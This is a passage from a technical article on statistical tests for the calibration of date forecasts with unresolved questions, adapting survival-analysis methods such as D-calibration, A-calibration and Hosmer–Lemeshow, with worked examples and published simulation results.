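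Drawing random values for the open questions makes the result depend partly on luck. If the four resolved questions stay fixed and values for the six open ones are drawn many times, the five-bin statistic averages 2.49, compared with 0.45 for D-calibration. A single set of draws can give anything from 0 to 12, so the p-value can be as high as 1 or as low as 0.02. A p-value below 0.05 requires all six draws to land in the fourth bin or all six in the fifth, which happens about once in 470 attempts. The random draws would hardly ever change the verdict in this example, but near the critical value two checkers with the same data could easily disagree. They could also repeat the draws until they liked the answer, so it makes sense to fix the random seed in advance or report the results of many draws.

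Randomising doesn't remove the circularity either. The six draws still come from a distribution that assumes the forecaster is calibrated, so they dilute any evidence of miscalibration from the resolved questions. Suorsa and Vehtari describe a similar method on the calendar scale, in which the analyst fills in censored event times with draws from the fitted model's predictions. They plot two Kaplan–Meier curves together, one that includes the filled-in times and one for the observations.

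### Questions censored at the start

Haider and colleagues warn that in the extreme case where a large part of the data consists of patients censored at time zero, any model passes, however badly it predicts the rest. Each of these patients has a survival probability of 1 at that moment, so the rule spreads each one evenly over every bin, which makes the bins look uniform.

In a set of forecasts, a question asked the day before the cutoff has almost the same effect. Its cutoff level is close to 0, so with five bins it adds about 0.2 to each. Suppose ten questions have all resolved with PIT values below 0.2. The statistic is 40, with a p-value of about 4 in 100 million. If the checker adds 33 brand-new questions, the statistic falls to 9.3 and the forecaster passes, although the new questions provide no evidence about the forecaster's accuracy.

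One precaution is to include only questions whose cutoff level has reached some minimum, such as 0.10. The checker should choose the minimum in advance and apply it to all questions, using the cutoff level rather than the PIT value for resolved ones. This rule doesn't depend on how any question turned out, so the expected bin shares stay correct.

### Which survival models passed

Haider and colleagues tested six models on eight medical datasets with between 170 and 2,402 patients, of whom 17% to 86% were censored. They counted a p-value of at least 0.05 as a pass. The simplest model, a Kaplan–Meier curve that gives every patient the same prediction, passed on all eight datasets. So did multi-task logistic regression, which predicts a separate curve for each patient. A Cox model with a penalty against overfitting passed on seven, and a random survival forest on five. A Weibull accelerated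 failure time model passed on three, as did an ordinary Cox model, which failed to run on two.

The results look different when the datasets are in order of censoring.

| Dataset | Patients | Censored | Models that passed | Lowest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma | 592 | 17.2% | 3 of 6 | below 0.001 |
| Mixed cancers | 2,402 | 36.6% | 2 of 6 | below 0.001 |
| Lymphoma | 240 | 42.5% | 4 of 5 | below 0.001 |
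| Glioma | 1,105 | 44.3% | 3 of 6 | below 0.001 |
| Colorectal cancer | 950 | 51.9% | 6 of 6 | 0.107 |
| Breast cancer (Dutch) | 295 | 73.2% | 4 of 5 | below 0.001 |
| Rectal cancer | 170 | 84.1% | 6 of 6 | 0.807 |
| Breast cancer (US genome project) | 1,095 | 86.2% | 6 of 6 | 0.757 |

Every model passed on the two most heavily censored datasets, with p-values of at least 0.75. If the test had the correct size, a perfectly calibrated model would get a p-value below 0.75 three times out of four. Three of the six models failed on the glioma dataset, but none failed on the US breast cancer dataset, which is almost the same size.

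Smoothing is a likely cause, but these results can't isolate its effect. The breast cancer dataset has about 150 deaths and the glioma dataset about 615, so any test would have less power on the breast cancer data. The models may also fit some diseases better than others. Heavy censoring did not guarantee a pass, since the accelerated failure time model failed on the Dutch data even though 73% of it was censored.

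There is probably a second reason why the Kaplan–Meier model's p-values round to 1.000 on all eight datasets. Haider and colleagues predicted each fifth of the patients from the other four-fifths. They sorted the patients by survival time before dividing them, so each fifth had nearly the same mix of survival times as the rest, which would make an average curve fit almost perfectly. This would explain why the p-value is just as high for glioblastoma, where only 17% of patients were censored.

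Haider and colleagues conclude that a patient should believe a model's curve whenever the p-value is above 0.05. This goes too far even without censoring, because failing to reject a model does not show that it is right. With 86% of patients censored, most of the weight in the bins came from the model's own predictions, so a pass is very weak evidence.

### Training a model on the statistic

A pass-or-fail verdict is little help in improving a model, but Chen notes that the chi-squared statistic can serve as a continuous score. Goldstein and colleagues turn a version of it into a training objective called X-CAL. They start with the squared difference between each bin's share of the weight and the bin's width, summed over the bins.

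Training needs a score that changes smoothly as the model changes. A bin count does not, because a PIT value that crosses the edge of a bin moves a whole unit at once. X-CAL therefore replaces the sharp edges with gradual ones. A PIT value u counts towards the bin from a to b with weight

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma (u - a)(b - u)}},$$

which is close to 1 inside the bin and close to 0 outside it when γ is large. Goldstein and colleagues set γ to 10,000. They treat censored cases with the same spreading rule as D-calibration, again with softened edges. The score then joins the model's usual training objective, and a multiplier sets how much calibration counts relative to fit. In their experiments on simulated data, hospital stays and brain cancer, among others, X-CAL improved D-calibration without much loss of likelihood or of accuracy in ranking patients by risk.

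X-CAL inherits the weakness of the spreading rule. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on 49 datasets, with censoring rates from zero to more than 95%. X-CAL scores improved artificially as censoring increased. Dening and colleagues warn that both X-CAL and D-calibration can make a model look well calibrated only because most of its test cases are censored. They still consider X-CAL informative for ranking models on the same data, where censoring is the same for every model.

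That reassurance is weaker for date forecasts. Two forecasters can answer the same open question with cutoff levels of 0.05 and 0.60. The rule spreads the first forecaster's unit almost evenly over the whole scale and puts all of the second's above 0.60. A forecaster who expects events late therefore gets much more smoothing from the same open questions than one who expects them soon, and a comparison of their scores partly reflects that difference.

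## Can a test avoid filling in outcomes from the forecast itself?

A-calibration avoids this by counting only the events that have happened. Simonsen and Waagepetersen proposed it in October 2025 as a replacement for D-calibration. Both tests sort PIT values into bins and compare an observed count N with an expected count E in each:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{(N_k - E_k)^2}{E_k}.$$

D-calibration keeps the expected count fixed and uses the forecast to fill in the observed count for open questions. A-calibration counts only resolved questions with PIT values in the bin and lowers the expected count to allow for questions that have dropped out.

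Akritas developed the underlying test much earlier, in *Pearson-type goodness-of-fit tests* (1988), for event times that may be censored at random. Hjort arrived at the same idea independently in 1990, according to Chimitova and Lemeshko's *A Comparative Analysis of Some Chi-Square Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Censored Data* (2014). Simonsen and Waagepetersen apply the test to PIT values instead of times, so each patient or question can have its own forecast distribution.

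### The expected count

Let G(t) be the share of questions with a cutoff level at or below t. The checker can see an event with PIT value t only if that question's cutoff level is higher than t, which has probability 1 − G(t). A calibrated forecaster's PIT values are uniform, so the expected number of visible events in bin $I_k$ is

$$E_k = n \int_{I_k} (1 - G(t))\,dt.$$

In a medical study G is usually unknown, because nobody learns when a patient who died would otherwise have left the study. Akritas's solution uses the assumption that event times and censoring times are independent. Let H(t) be the share of cases that have left observation by level t for either reason. A case still under observation at t has had no event and has not been censored, so 1 − H(t) = (1 − G(t))(1 − t). The data give an estimate of H, written Ĥ, and substituting it gives

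$$E_k = \int_{I_k} \frac{n\,(1 - \hat H(t))}{1 - t}\,dt.$$

The numerator is the number of questions still at risk at level t, and 1/(1 − t) is the hazard of a uniform distribution. The formula multiplies the number at risk by the rate at which events would occur if the forecaster were calibrated, and adds up the product across the bin.

The one-sample log-rank test uses the same accounting. A question that leaves observation at level u, through an event or at its cutoff, contributes to all the bins together

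$$\int_0^u \frac{dt}{1 - t} = -\ln(1 - u),$$

which is its Cox–Snell residual. The expected counts in all the bins therefore add up to the sum of the residuals. A-calibration takes the expected number of events from the log-rank test and divides it among the bins, so a surplus at one level can no longer hide a shortfall at another.

Very recent questions also have little effect on A-calibration. Under D-calibration, 33 brand-new questions were enough to turn a clear rejection into a pass. If each has a cutoff level of 0.001, the 33 together add only 0.033 to A-calibration's expected count and nothing to its observed count.

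### Why K degrees of freedom

The statistic has approximately a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom for K bins, compared with K − 1 for D-calibration. In an ordinary chi-squared test, the observed and expected counts both add up to the number of cases, so their differences sum to zero and the last difference is fixed once the others are known. Akritas's expected counts add up to the sum of the residuals, which need not equal the number of events. The differences therefore need not sum to zero, and no degree of freedom is lost.

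Akritas points out that this allows a test with a single bin, where an ordinary chi-squared test would always give zero. With one bin, A-calibration's statistic is (O − E)²/E, the square of the classical log-rank Z.

### The ten questions in two bins

No question has a cutoff level above 0.60, so the example uses two bins, one from 0 to 0.2 and one from 0.2 to 0.6.

| Question | Last level observed | Expected events, 0–0.2 | Expected events, 0.2–0.6 |
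|---|---|---|---|
| A (resolved) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| E (open) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| B (resolved) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0 |
| F (open) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0 |
| C (resolved) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| G (open) | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| D (resolved) | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| H (open) | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| I (open) | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| J (open) | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Expected total, before rounding | | 1.85 | 1.82 |
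| Observed total | | 2 | 2 |

The two expected counts add up to 3.66, as in the log-rank test. The statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(2 - 1.85)^2}{1.85} + \frac{(2 - 1.82)^2}{1.82} = 0.03.$$

The 5% critical value for two degrees of freedom is 5.99, and the p-value is about 0.98. D-calibration gave the same p-value, but six of the ten units in that test came from the forecast.

The chi-squared approximation is unreliable with expected counts below 2, and it fails differently for late and early events. If none of the ten events had happened, as in the earlier case, the expected counts would be 2.11 and 2.48. An empty bin contributes its expected count to the statistic, so the total would be 4.59. The p-value would then be 0.10, even though the forecasts give this outcome a probability of 1%. No other outcome produces higher expected counts, so the test can never reject because of a shortage of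 events in both bins, however bad the forecasts are. The one-bin version does reject in this case, as the log-rank test did.

Early events, by contrast, lower the expected count. This produces the skew that Danzer and colleagues found in the log-rank test, and it can make A-calibration reject too often.

Fernández and Gretton ran Akritas's test with four bins on simulated data for which the hypothesis was true. With 30 cases and a nominal 5% level, the test rejected the hypothesis 8.7% of the time when 30% of the cases were censored and 10.15% of the time when half were. With 200 cases, the rates were 5.65% and 5.5%. They suggest that having to estimate the censoring distribution contributes to the excess rejections in small samples.

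Someone checking date forecasts can avoid the approximation. Unlike a medical researcher, the checker knows the cutoff level of every question, including the resolved ones, and can use these levels to simulate a calibrated forecaster. The checker draws a uniform PIT value for each of the ten questions, treats those below their cutoff levels as resolved, and calculates the statistic. Repeating this thousands of times gives a critical value for these ten questions that accounts for the small counts. The simulation assumes that the questions are independent.

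### How A-calibration and D-calibration compare in simulations

Simonsen and Waagepetersen compared the tests on simulated patients whose event times followed a Weibull model, a common survival distribution with a scale and a shape parameter. Each patient's scale depended on four predictors. The tested model was either the true one or one with the wrong shape, the wrong scale or a missing predictor. Each test used ten equal bins and a nominal 5% significance level.

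They ran each setting 20,000 times, with either 100 or 1,000 patients and up to 50% censored. Censoring followed one of three schemes. In the memoryless scheme, patients dropped out at a constant rate. In the uniform scheme, censoring times were spread evenly from zero to a limit. In the zero-censoring scheme, each patient either dropped out at the start or was never censored.

With 1,000 patients and 20% memoryless censoring, D-calibration rejected the true model only 1.7% of the time. A figure caption in the same paper gives 1.3% for what seems to be the same setting. Two runs of 20,000 would rarely differ that much by chance, so one of the numbers may be a mistake, but both are far below 5%. A-calibration's rejection rate approached 5% as the number of patients grew, while D-calibration's settled at a lower value that depended on the censoring.

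A test that rejects more often will detect more bad models, so Simonsen and Waagepetersen also lowered A-calibration's significance level to match D-calibration's actual rate of false rejections. A-calibration still had more power against models with the wrong shape, which suggests that D-calibration's low rate of false rejections explains only part of the difference. Filling in outcomes may not explain the rest, because A-calibration was also at least as good at detecting a wrong shape when there was no censoring. Akritas had seen the same advantage over the ordinary chi-squared test in his uncensored simulations.

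More censoring reduced the power of both tests, but it usually affected D-calibration more. With 1,000 patients and the shape parameter set to 0.8 times its true value, A-calibration rejected the model nearly every time, even when half the patients were censored.

D-calibration did slightly better in a comparison with 100 patients and little censoring, and in some of the runs without censoring in which the model had the wrong scale. The paper's summary that A-calibration had "similar or superior power" in all cases is therefore a little too strong, though the exceptions were small. The comparisons with 100 patients also need some caution, because Akritas's test can reject too often in small samples, which would make its power look higher than it is.

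### The Rotterdam breast-cancer study

In the same paper, Simonsen and Waagepetersen tested the methods on records of 2,982 breast-cancer patients from the Rotterdam tumour bank, 57% of whom were censored. They fitted a Weibull model that used only the patient's age, another that used all the available predictors, and a random survival forest. They repeatedly split the patients at random, fitted the models to 70% of them and tested the predictions on the other 30%. The table gives averages over 5,000 splits.

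| Model | A-calibration p-value | D-calibration p-value | Calibration slope at five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, age only | 0.019 | 0.341 | 0.592 |
| Weibull, all predictors | 0.114 | 0.498 | 1.106 |
| Random survival forest | 0.336 | 0.702 | 1.086 |

The slope should be 1, and a value well below 1 usually means that the predictions are too extreme. The age-only model was the worst on this and every other measure in the study, but it would still pass the D-calibration test. In one split, its D-calibration p-value was even higher than that of the model with all the predictors.

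An average of p-values is not a p-value, and the 5,000 splits reuse the same patients. But an average as low as 0.019 is possible only if A-calibration rejected the age-only model in at least 61% of the splits. The study is good evidence that D-calibration can miss a fault that A-calibration detects. It cannot show how often either test is right on real data, because nobody knows the true distribution.

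Simonsen and Waagepetersen stress that no practical model is exactly true, so with a large enough sample, a test will reject even a good one. For a yes-or-no verdict, they suggest a stricter significance level, such as 1%. The p-value can also serve as a score, but scores are comparable only between datasets of the same size and type with the same bins. The p-value therefore can't rank two forecasters who answered different sets of questions.

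### Where to put the bins and where to stop

In A-calibration, as in D-calibration, the checker chooses the bins, and Simonsen and Waagepetersen concede that the choice is arbitrary. It can change the result a lot in a small set. If the boundary for the ten questions moves from 0.2 to 0.4, the lower bin has 4 events against 3.08 expected, the upper bin has none against 0.59, and the p-value falls from 0.98 to 0.65.

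One rule, which Chimitova and Lemeshko take from Bagdonavičius and co-workers, is to give every bin the same expected number of events. For the ten questions, this puts the boundary at 0.198, almost exactly where it was in the worked example. The rule may give a test less power than other bins would. Chimitova and Lemeshko ran simulations with 200 cases, half of them censored on average, and used a related chi-squared test to detect that data came from a gamma distribution instead of a Weibull. At a nominal 10% level, the test's power was 0.22 with equal numbers of observed events per bin, 0.23 with equal expected numbers, and 0.29 with bins chosen to best detect that particular error, which a checker seldom knows in advance.

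The other limitation is new to A-calibration and arises when follow-up is bounded. The PIT values under observation then stop at some level below 1, so the bins have to stop there too. Simonsen and Waagepetersen use the highest level in the data as the end point. They acknowledge that Akritas's theory does not cover this choice, though it worked well in their simulations with uniform censoring.

Follow-up is usually bounded when date forecasts are checked at a single cutoff. This is less of a difficulty than in medicine because the checker can set the end point without looking at the outcomes. For example, the highest cutoff level among the ten questions is 0.60 whether or not question J has resolved. An end point set at the highest level in the data would depend on the result, since that level would have been 0.50 if J had resolved at 0.15. With an end point fixed in advance, the observed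 and expected counts still agree on average for a calibrated forecaster, and simulated critical values can account for the remaining difficulty.

### Tests without bins

Simonsen and Waagepetersen suggest, as future work, adapting the Kolmogorov–Smirnov or Anderson–Darling test to censored PIT values. Statisticians have been adapting such tests to censored data since the 1970s, and *R package GofCens*, an article about software for testing right-censored data, describes several versions. The critical values of the adapted tests depend on the censoring, as with the Kaplan–Meier check.

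Many of these tests compare the Kaplan–Meier curve with the hypothesised distribution, and the end of the curve causes trouble. Escanciano and de Uña-Álvarez (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Censored and Truncated Data*, explain that the usual theory stops short of the highest observable value, so the tests may miss errors in the far tail. Extending the theory to the whole range requires that

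$$\int \frac{dF}{1 - G} < \infty,$$

so censoring must not remove too many cases before the latest events. Date forecasts whose cutoff levels all lie below 1 fail this condition, because 1 − G reaches zero while some of the PIT scale is still unobserved.

Their own test does not use the Kaplan–Meier curve. It starts from the same difference as A-calibration, observed events minus accumulated hazard, but follows that difference continuously along the scale. Let M(t) be the number of events observed up to level t minus the number expected. For a fully specified forecast, the statistic on the PIT scale is

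$$Q = \frac{1}{n^2} \iint K(x, y)\,dM(x)\,dM(y),$$

where the kernel K(x, y) is a function that typically gives more weight to pairs of levels that are close together. A surplus of events concentrated in one part of the scale therefore makes Q large, wherever that part is. A-calibration is in effect a cruder version in which two levels count as close if they fall in the same bin and as unrelated otherwise.

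Critical values come from a multiplier bootstrap. The checker multiplies each question's contribution by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, recalculates Q, and repeats this many times to see how large Q gets by chance. The method also handles cases that enter observation late, using the same correction as the Kaplan–Meier curve.

Fernández and Gretton built a kernel test for censored PIT values in 2018. It spreads each open question evenly between its cutoff level and 1, exactly as D-calibration does, but it takes its critical values from a bootstrap instead of the chi-squared distribution, and its size is close to correct. In simulations with 30 cases, one version rejected a true hypothesis 5.1% of the time with 30% censoring and 4.45% with 50%. Filling in outcomes therefore doesn't have to make a test conservative, and simulated critical values would correct D-calibration's size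 too.

The kernel test can also detect errors that other tests miss. Fernández and Gretton simulated events whose true hazard rose and fell in waves around the hypothesised rate. With 200 cases and the fastest waves, the kernel test rejected the false hypothesis about 90% of the time, compared with 32% for Akritas's test and 5% for the log-rank test. When the true hazard was a constant multiple of the hypothesised one, the log-rank test did best, as expected from theory, and the kernel test did nearly as well with 100 cases.

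A kernel has a length scale, which sets how far apart two levels can be and still count as close. A length scale is less abrupt than bin boundaries, but the choice of scale still affects which errors the test detects. Escanciano and de Uña-Álvarez note that no kernel is best against every alternative.

Tests without bins are not always more powerful. Chimitova and Lemeshko compared their chi-squared test, using the best possible bins, with versions of the Kolmogorov, Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling tests for censored data, which don't use bins. With half the data censored, the chi-squared test had a power of 0.20 against one kind of error, compared with 0.17 to 0.18 for the others. Against another kind, it had a power of 0.52, compared with 0.47 to 0.56 for the others.

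Newer bin-free tests for complete data do not directly solve this problem. Covington and Miller (2025), in *A powerful goodness-of-fit test using the probability integral transform of order statistics*, sort the PIT values and check whether each is unusually high or low given another value in the list. Their test is much better than the standard ones at finding a local bump or gap in an otherwise uniform distribution. But it requires a PIT value for every question, so anyone using it while some questions are open would first have to draw the missing values at random, which again fills in outcomes from the forecast.

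## What can be checked at a single point in time?

The simplest check compares the forecast probabilities that events will happen by one chosen time with whether they did, regardless of their exact dates. Haider and colleagues use the term 1-calibration for agreement between these probabilities and the yes-or-no outcomes, because it concerns one time rather than a whole distribution.

The usual test is the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which Hosmer and Lemeshow published in 1980 for models of yes-or-no outcomes. The checker sorts the cases by forecast probability and splits them into B groups, commonly ten of equal size. If group j has $n_j$ cases with an average forecast probability of $\bar p_j$, the forecasts imply $E_j = n_j \bar p_j$ events in it. With $O_j$ for the observed number, the statistic is

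$$\chi^2_{HL} = \sum_{j=1}^{B} \frac{(O_j - E_j)^2}{E_j (1 - \bar p_j)}.$$

Each term divides a squared gap by the approximate variance of the count. Haider and colleagues applied the test to two models of glioblastoma survival at the median time in the data, about a year. The statistic was 5.99 for multi-task logistic regression (p = 0.741) and 321.44 for a random survival forest (p < 0.001).

Sorting forecasts by probability can expose errors that cancel in the total. The forecaster who swapped the distributions for bridges and treaties expected the right number of events overall, so the mistake would not show up in the total. But among the events forecast at 10%, 90% would have happened.

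### Counting events at the cutoff

If the chosen time is the cutoff, the checker knows whether each event has happened by then. A question that is still open counts as a "no", so the checker doesn't need to correct for censoring or guess when the open events will happen.

The expected number of events is the sum of the cutoff levels. For the ten questions this is 3.5, and 4 events happened. A question with cutoff level c contributes c(1 − c) to the variance if the questions are independent, which gives a total of 2.05. The comparison is therefore

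$$z = \frac{4 - 3.5}{\sqrt{2.05}} = 0.35,$$

which is no evidence of miscalibration. Unlike the log-rank test's expected number of 3.66, the 3.5 depends only on the forecasts and the cutoff, and it would be the same whichever events had happened.

Splitting the questions into two groups of five gives the following comparison.

| Questions | Cutoff levels | Expected events | Observed events |
|---|---|---|---|
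| A, B, E, F, G | 0.10 to 0.30 | 1.1 | 2 |
| C, D, H, I, J | 0.40 to 0.60 | 2.4 | 2 |

The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic is 0.94 + 0.13 = 1.07. Its p-value depends on the degrees of freedom. The textbook rule of B − 2 gives zero for two groups, but that rule is for a logistic regression tested on the data used to fit it. Guffey (2012) notes in *Hosmer-Lemeshow goodness-of-fit test* that such a fit makes the expected and observed totals equal, so part of the agreement is automatic.

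A forecaster who gave probabilities in advance did not fit them to the outcomes, so the test should use B degrees of freedom, one for each group. Simonsen and Waagepetersen make the same distinction for their own test, which evaluates one specific predictive model rather than a family of models. With ten large groups, using eight degrees of freedom instead of ten would reject a calibrated forecaster about 11% of the time at a nominal 5% level. For the two groups here, the p-value is 0.59 with two degrees of freedom.

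### The exact version for small sets

The chi-squared and normal approximations are doubtful with so few events, but the checker doesn't need them. The number of events among independent questions with different probabilities has a Poisson-binomial distribution, and a short calculation gives it exactly. Let $P_k$ be the probability of k events among the questions so far. Adding a question with cutoff level c changes it to

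$$P_k^{\text{new}} = (1 - c)\,P_k + c\,P_{k-1},$$

since either the new event did not happen and the others supplied all k, or it did and the others supplied k − 1. Question E alone gives probabilities of 0.90 for no events and 0.10 for one. Adding question A, with a cutoff level of 0.20, gives 0.72 for none, 0.26 for one and 0.02 for two. After all ten questions, the distribution for a calibrated forecaster is as follows.

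| Events by the cutoff | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.010 | 0.064 | 0.173 | 0.264 | 0.251 | 0.155 | 0.063 | 0.019 |

The chance of four or more events is 0.49, so the observed four is not unusual. A two-sided test that allows at most 2.5% in each tail rejects the forecasts only if none of the ten events has happened or at least seven have. Its actual size is 3.0% rather than 5% because the count can only take whole values. Neither D-calibration nor the two-bin version of A-calibration rejects the forecasts when no events have happened.

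The same calculation works within each group. A calibrated forecaster would see two or more events in the lower group 30% of the time, and would see two or fewer in the upper group 54% of the time.

### A fixed delay after each forecast

A checker may instead want to know whether the forecaster's two-year probabilities are calibrated, regardless of when each forecast was made. This is useful if a forecaster is good at short range and poor at long range, because a single cutoff mixes questions of different ages. But a question that is one year old and still open has no two-year outcome yet, so the checker again has to account for censoring.

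Suppose a group contains 20 questions, each with a 40% forecast that its event will happen within the first two years. Twelve of the questions are at least two years old. Three of their events happened in the first year and three in the second. The other eight questions are exactly one year old. One of their events has happened, and seven questions are still open.

Counting the seven open questions as failures gives 7 events out of 20, or 35%, which is too low because some of those events may still happen in time. Leaving them out gives 7 out of 13, or 54%, which is generally too high because, among the young questions, it keeps only those that have already resolved.

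The D'Agostino–Nam test uses a Kaplan–Meier curve within each group to estimate the share of questions whose events happen within two years. In the first year, all 20 questions are at risk and 4 events happen, so the curve falls to 16/20 = 0.80. The seven young questions then drop out, leaving nine older ones. Events happen for three of these in the second year, so the curve ends at 0.80 × 6/9 = 0.53. The estimated share of events is 0.47, or 9.3 of the 20 questions, while the forecasts imply 8.

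The test puts this estimate where the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic has the observed count:

$$\chi^2_{DN} = \sum_{j=1}^{B} \frac{\big(n_j(1 - \widehat{KM}_j(t^*)) - E_j\big)^2}{E_j (1 - \bar p_j)}.$$

Here t\* is the chosen delay and $\widehat{KM}_j(t^*)$ is the height of the group's curve at that delay. D'Agostino and Nam use B − 1 degrees of freedom for fitted models, but B is again the better choice for forecasts made in advance.

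Another approach, inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting, weights the observed cases so that they also represent similar ones that have dropped out. Graf and co-workers introduced it in 1999 for the Brier score, the average squared error of a set of probabilities, and Haider and colleagues describe that use. Let Ĝ(t) be the estimated chance that a case is still uncensored at time t. A case with an event at time t ≤ t\* gets a weight of 1/Ĝ(t), and a case that passes t\* without an event gets 1/Ĝ(t\*). A case censored before t\* gets zero weight but is still used to estimate Ĝ.

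In the group of 20, nothing is censored during the first year, so the four events in that year each have a weight of 1. Of the 16 questions without an event after one year, 9 stay under observation, so Ĝ falls to 9/16 and each of the three later events has a weight of 16/9, or about 1.78. The weighted total is 4 + 5.33 = 9.33 events, the same as the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

The two methods agree here because the weights come from the same group. A checker who uses one set of weights for all groups also assumes that censoring is unrelated to the forecast probabilities. This is false if the newest questions mostly have low forecast probabilities. Weights can also become very large. If only one question in twenty were old enough, each late event would count as about twenty.

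A simpler option for date forecasts is to use only questions that were at least two years old at the cutoff. The rule must apply equally to resolved and open questions, so the younger question that has already resolved must be excluded too. The twelve older questions give 6 events against 4.8 expected, with every outcome known. Excluding the younger questions loses little precision in this example. The standard error of the estimated share is 0.144 with the twelve older questions and 0.139 with all twenty, because the younger ones add information about the first year only.

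### False rejections and a repair

The D'Agostino–Nam statistic corrects the observed count for censoring but calculates the denominator as if every outcome were known. In the group of 20, that denominator implies a variance of 0.012 for the share of events, while Greenwood's formula, which allows for the questions that dropped out, gives 0.019. If the denominator is too small in every group, the statistic tends to be too large, and the test rejects calibrated forecasts too often.

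To measure the problem, Guffey simulated 5,000 datasets per setting from a known Cox model, fitted a Cox model to each and tested the fit. The table shows how often the D'Agostino–Nam test rejected at a nominal 5% level, with five groups and a constant baseline hazard.

| Share censored | 100 cases | 500 cases | 1,000 cases | 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
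| 30% | 3.6% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 13.2% | 18.9% | 20.1% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 47.6% | 68.9% | 75.3% | 88.1% |

These results show no single safe limit on censoring. With a strong predictor, as in the table, excess rejections begin between 30% and 50% censoring. With a weaker predictor, the test's rejection rate was close to 5% at 10% censoring and well above it at 30%.

More data made the problem worse, probably because Guffey checked the models at the latest observed time. By then only a few cases in each group are still at risk, however large the group was at first, but the denominator counts every case in the group as informative. Checking at half that time cut the false-rejection rate from between 25% and 31% to about 6% with ten groups, 500 or 1,000 cases, and half the cases censored.

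Calibration at a fixed time is harder to check when more cases are censored before that time, so choosing an earlier time can avoid most of the difficulty. Demler, Paynter and Cook (2018), in *Reclassification calibration test for censored survival data*, use a study of 27,464 women in which 36.6% were censored before year 10 but only 1.4% before year 8.

Guffey also found that the test formula printed in D'Agostino and Nam's 2004 article lacks a factor of $n_j$ in the numerator. In most of Guffey's simulations, the test with this error rejected less than 5% of the time, and its rejection rate fell almost to zero as the sample grew.

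Demler, Paynter and Cook repaired the test in 2015 by replacing the denominator with Greenwood's variance. In their Greenwood–Nam–D'Agostino test, the statistic is

$$\chi^2_{GND} = \sum_{j=1}^{B} \frac{\big(1 - \widehat{KM}_j(t^*) - \bar p_j\big)^2}{\widehat{\text{Var}}\big(\widehat{KM}_j(t^*)\big)}.$$

For the group of 20, the repair reduces the contribution to the statistic from 0.37 to 0.23. Demler and colleagues (2018) tested the repair on simulated samples with 0%, 25% or 50% censoring, in which about 10% of cases had an event. The false-rejection rate stayed within 5% and was sometimes well below it. The unrepaired test became too conservative as censoring rose, which is the opposite of Guffey's result. The two studies used different groupings and event rates, and neither explains the conflict. The safest conclusion is that the unrepaired test's false-rejection rate is unreliable under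 heavy censoring and can be too high or too low depending on the setting.

The repaired test needs enough events in every group. Greenwood's formula can underestimate the variance by up to 25% in small groups, so Demler and colleagues merge any group with fewer than five events with a neighbour. A group with no events has an estimated variance of zero, which makes the statistic undefined. The ten-question example has only four events in total, which is too few for this test even as a single group.

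### Choosing the groups

The result also depends on how the checker groups the ten questions. Putting the three with the lowest cutoff levels in one group and the other seven in another raises the p-value from 0.59 to 0.74. Yadlowsky, Basu and Tian (2019), in *A Calibration Metric for Risk Scores with Survival Data*, warn that this subjective choice can make goodness-of-fit tests misleading. They prefer to estimate the average calibration error with a confidence interval.

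*Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI) for survival models* (2020) replaces the groups with a smooth curve of observed against predicted probability. Its index is the average absolute difference between those probabilities. Both approaches measure the size of an error, which a p-value does not, but a smooth curve through ten yes-or-no outcomes would mean very little.

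Grouping forecasts by something other than the forecaster's own probabilities can reveal errors that grouping by those probabilities misses. Demler and colleagues grouped simulated patients by the risk categories of two models at once, one of which lacked an important predictor. Their test had 80% power to detect the poorer model when the missing predictor had a hazard ratio of roughly 2. The ordinary Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected that model only 5% of the time, no more often than it would reject a correct one. A model that lacks a predictor can still be right on average within groups formed from its own probabilities. If two people have forecast the same events, a checker can group one person's forecasts by the other's probabilities.

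### What the event dates would add

A check at a single date cannot detect timing errors before that date. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 50% chance of happening by the cutoff, and exactly 50 happen. The forecasts pass the check even if all 50 events happened while F was still below 0.05, which would mean that the forecaster badly underestimated the early risk. Any test of PIT values would then reject the forecasts, because half of the values would fall below 0.05, where only 5% should.

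The loss is much smaller for an error that runs through the whole period. Suppose that events arrive at a constant multiple of the forecast rate, and every question has cutoff level c. The share of the available information about that multiple which the bare count retains is

$$\frac{(1 - c)\,[\ln(1 - c)]^2}{c^2}.$$

The count retains about 93% of the information at a cutoff level of 0.60 and 65% at 0.90. For the ten questions, whose levels differ, it retains about 96%. Event dates therefore add little to a check for uniformly early or late forecasts soon after the questions open, but become more useful as the cutoff levels rise.

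In return for this loss, the check at a common cutoff has few requirements. For each question, the forecaster needs to supply only the probability that the event happens by the cutoff, not a whole distribution. The check also works when a forecast puts a large probability on a single day or on "never". The expected count is right even if the questions are related, but the variance and the Poisson-binomial distribution require independence.

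The check also works for coarse forecasts. In *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities*, Ghawami (2026) audited neural networks that predict cancer survival from tissue images and genetic data. Their survival curves have only four or five distinct values. When Ghawami shuffled one model's predictions among the patients, the predictions still passed D-calibration (p = 0.80) but failed 1-calibration (p = 0.0001). This was a single shuffle, but the failure is easy to explain, because patients with high predicted risk no longer died more often than the others.

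Passing a calibration test is weak evidence of calibration when the test has few events. Of Ghawami's 290 tests of 1-calibration, 166 rejected calibration after a correction for multiple testing. Only 5 of the 55 tests for uterine cancer did, but those tests had about 15 events each, and Ghawami concedes that the models may be calibrated or the tests may be too weak. Most of the 290 tests used survival curves that Ghawami had reconstructed from risk scores, and the reconstruction may account for some of the rejections.

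### Why the date must come first

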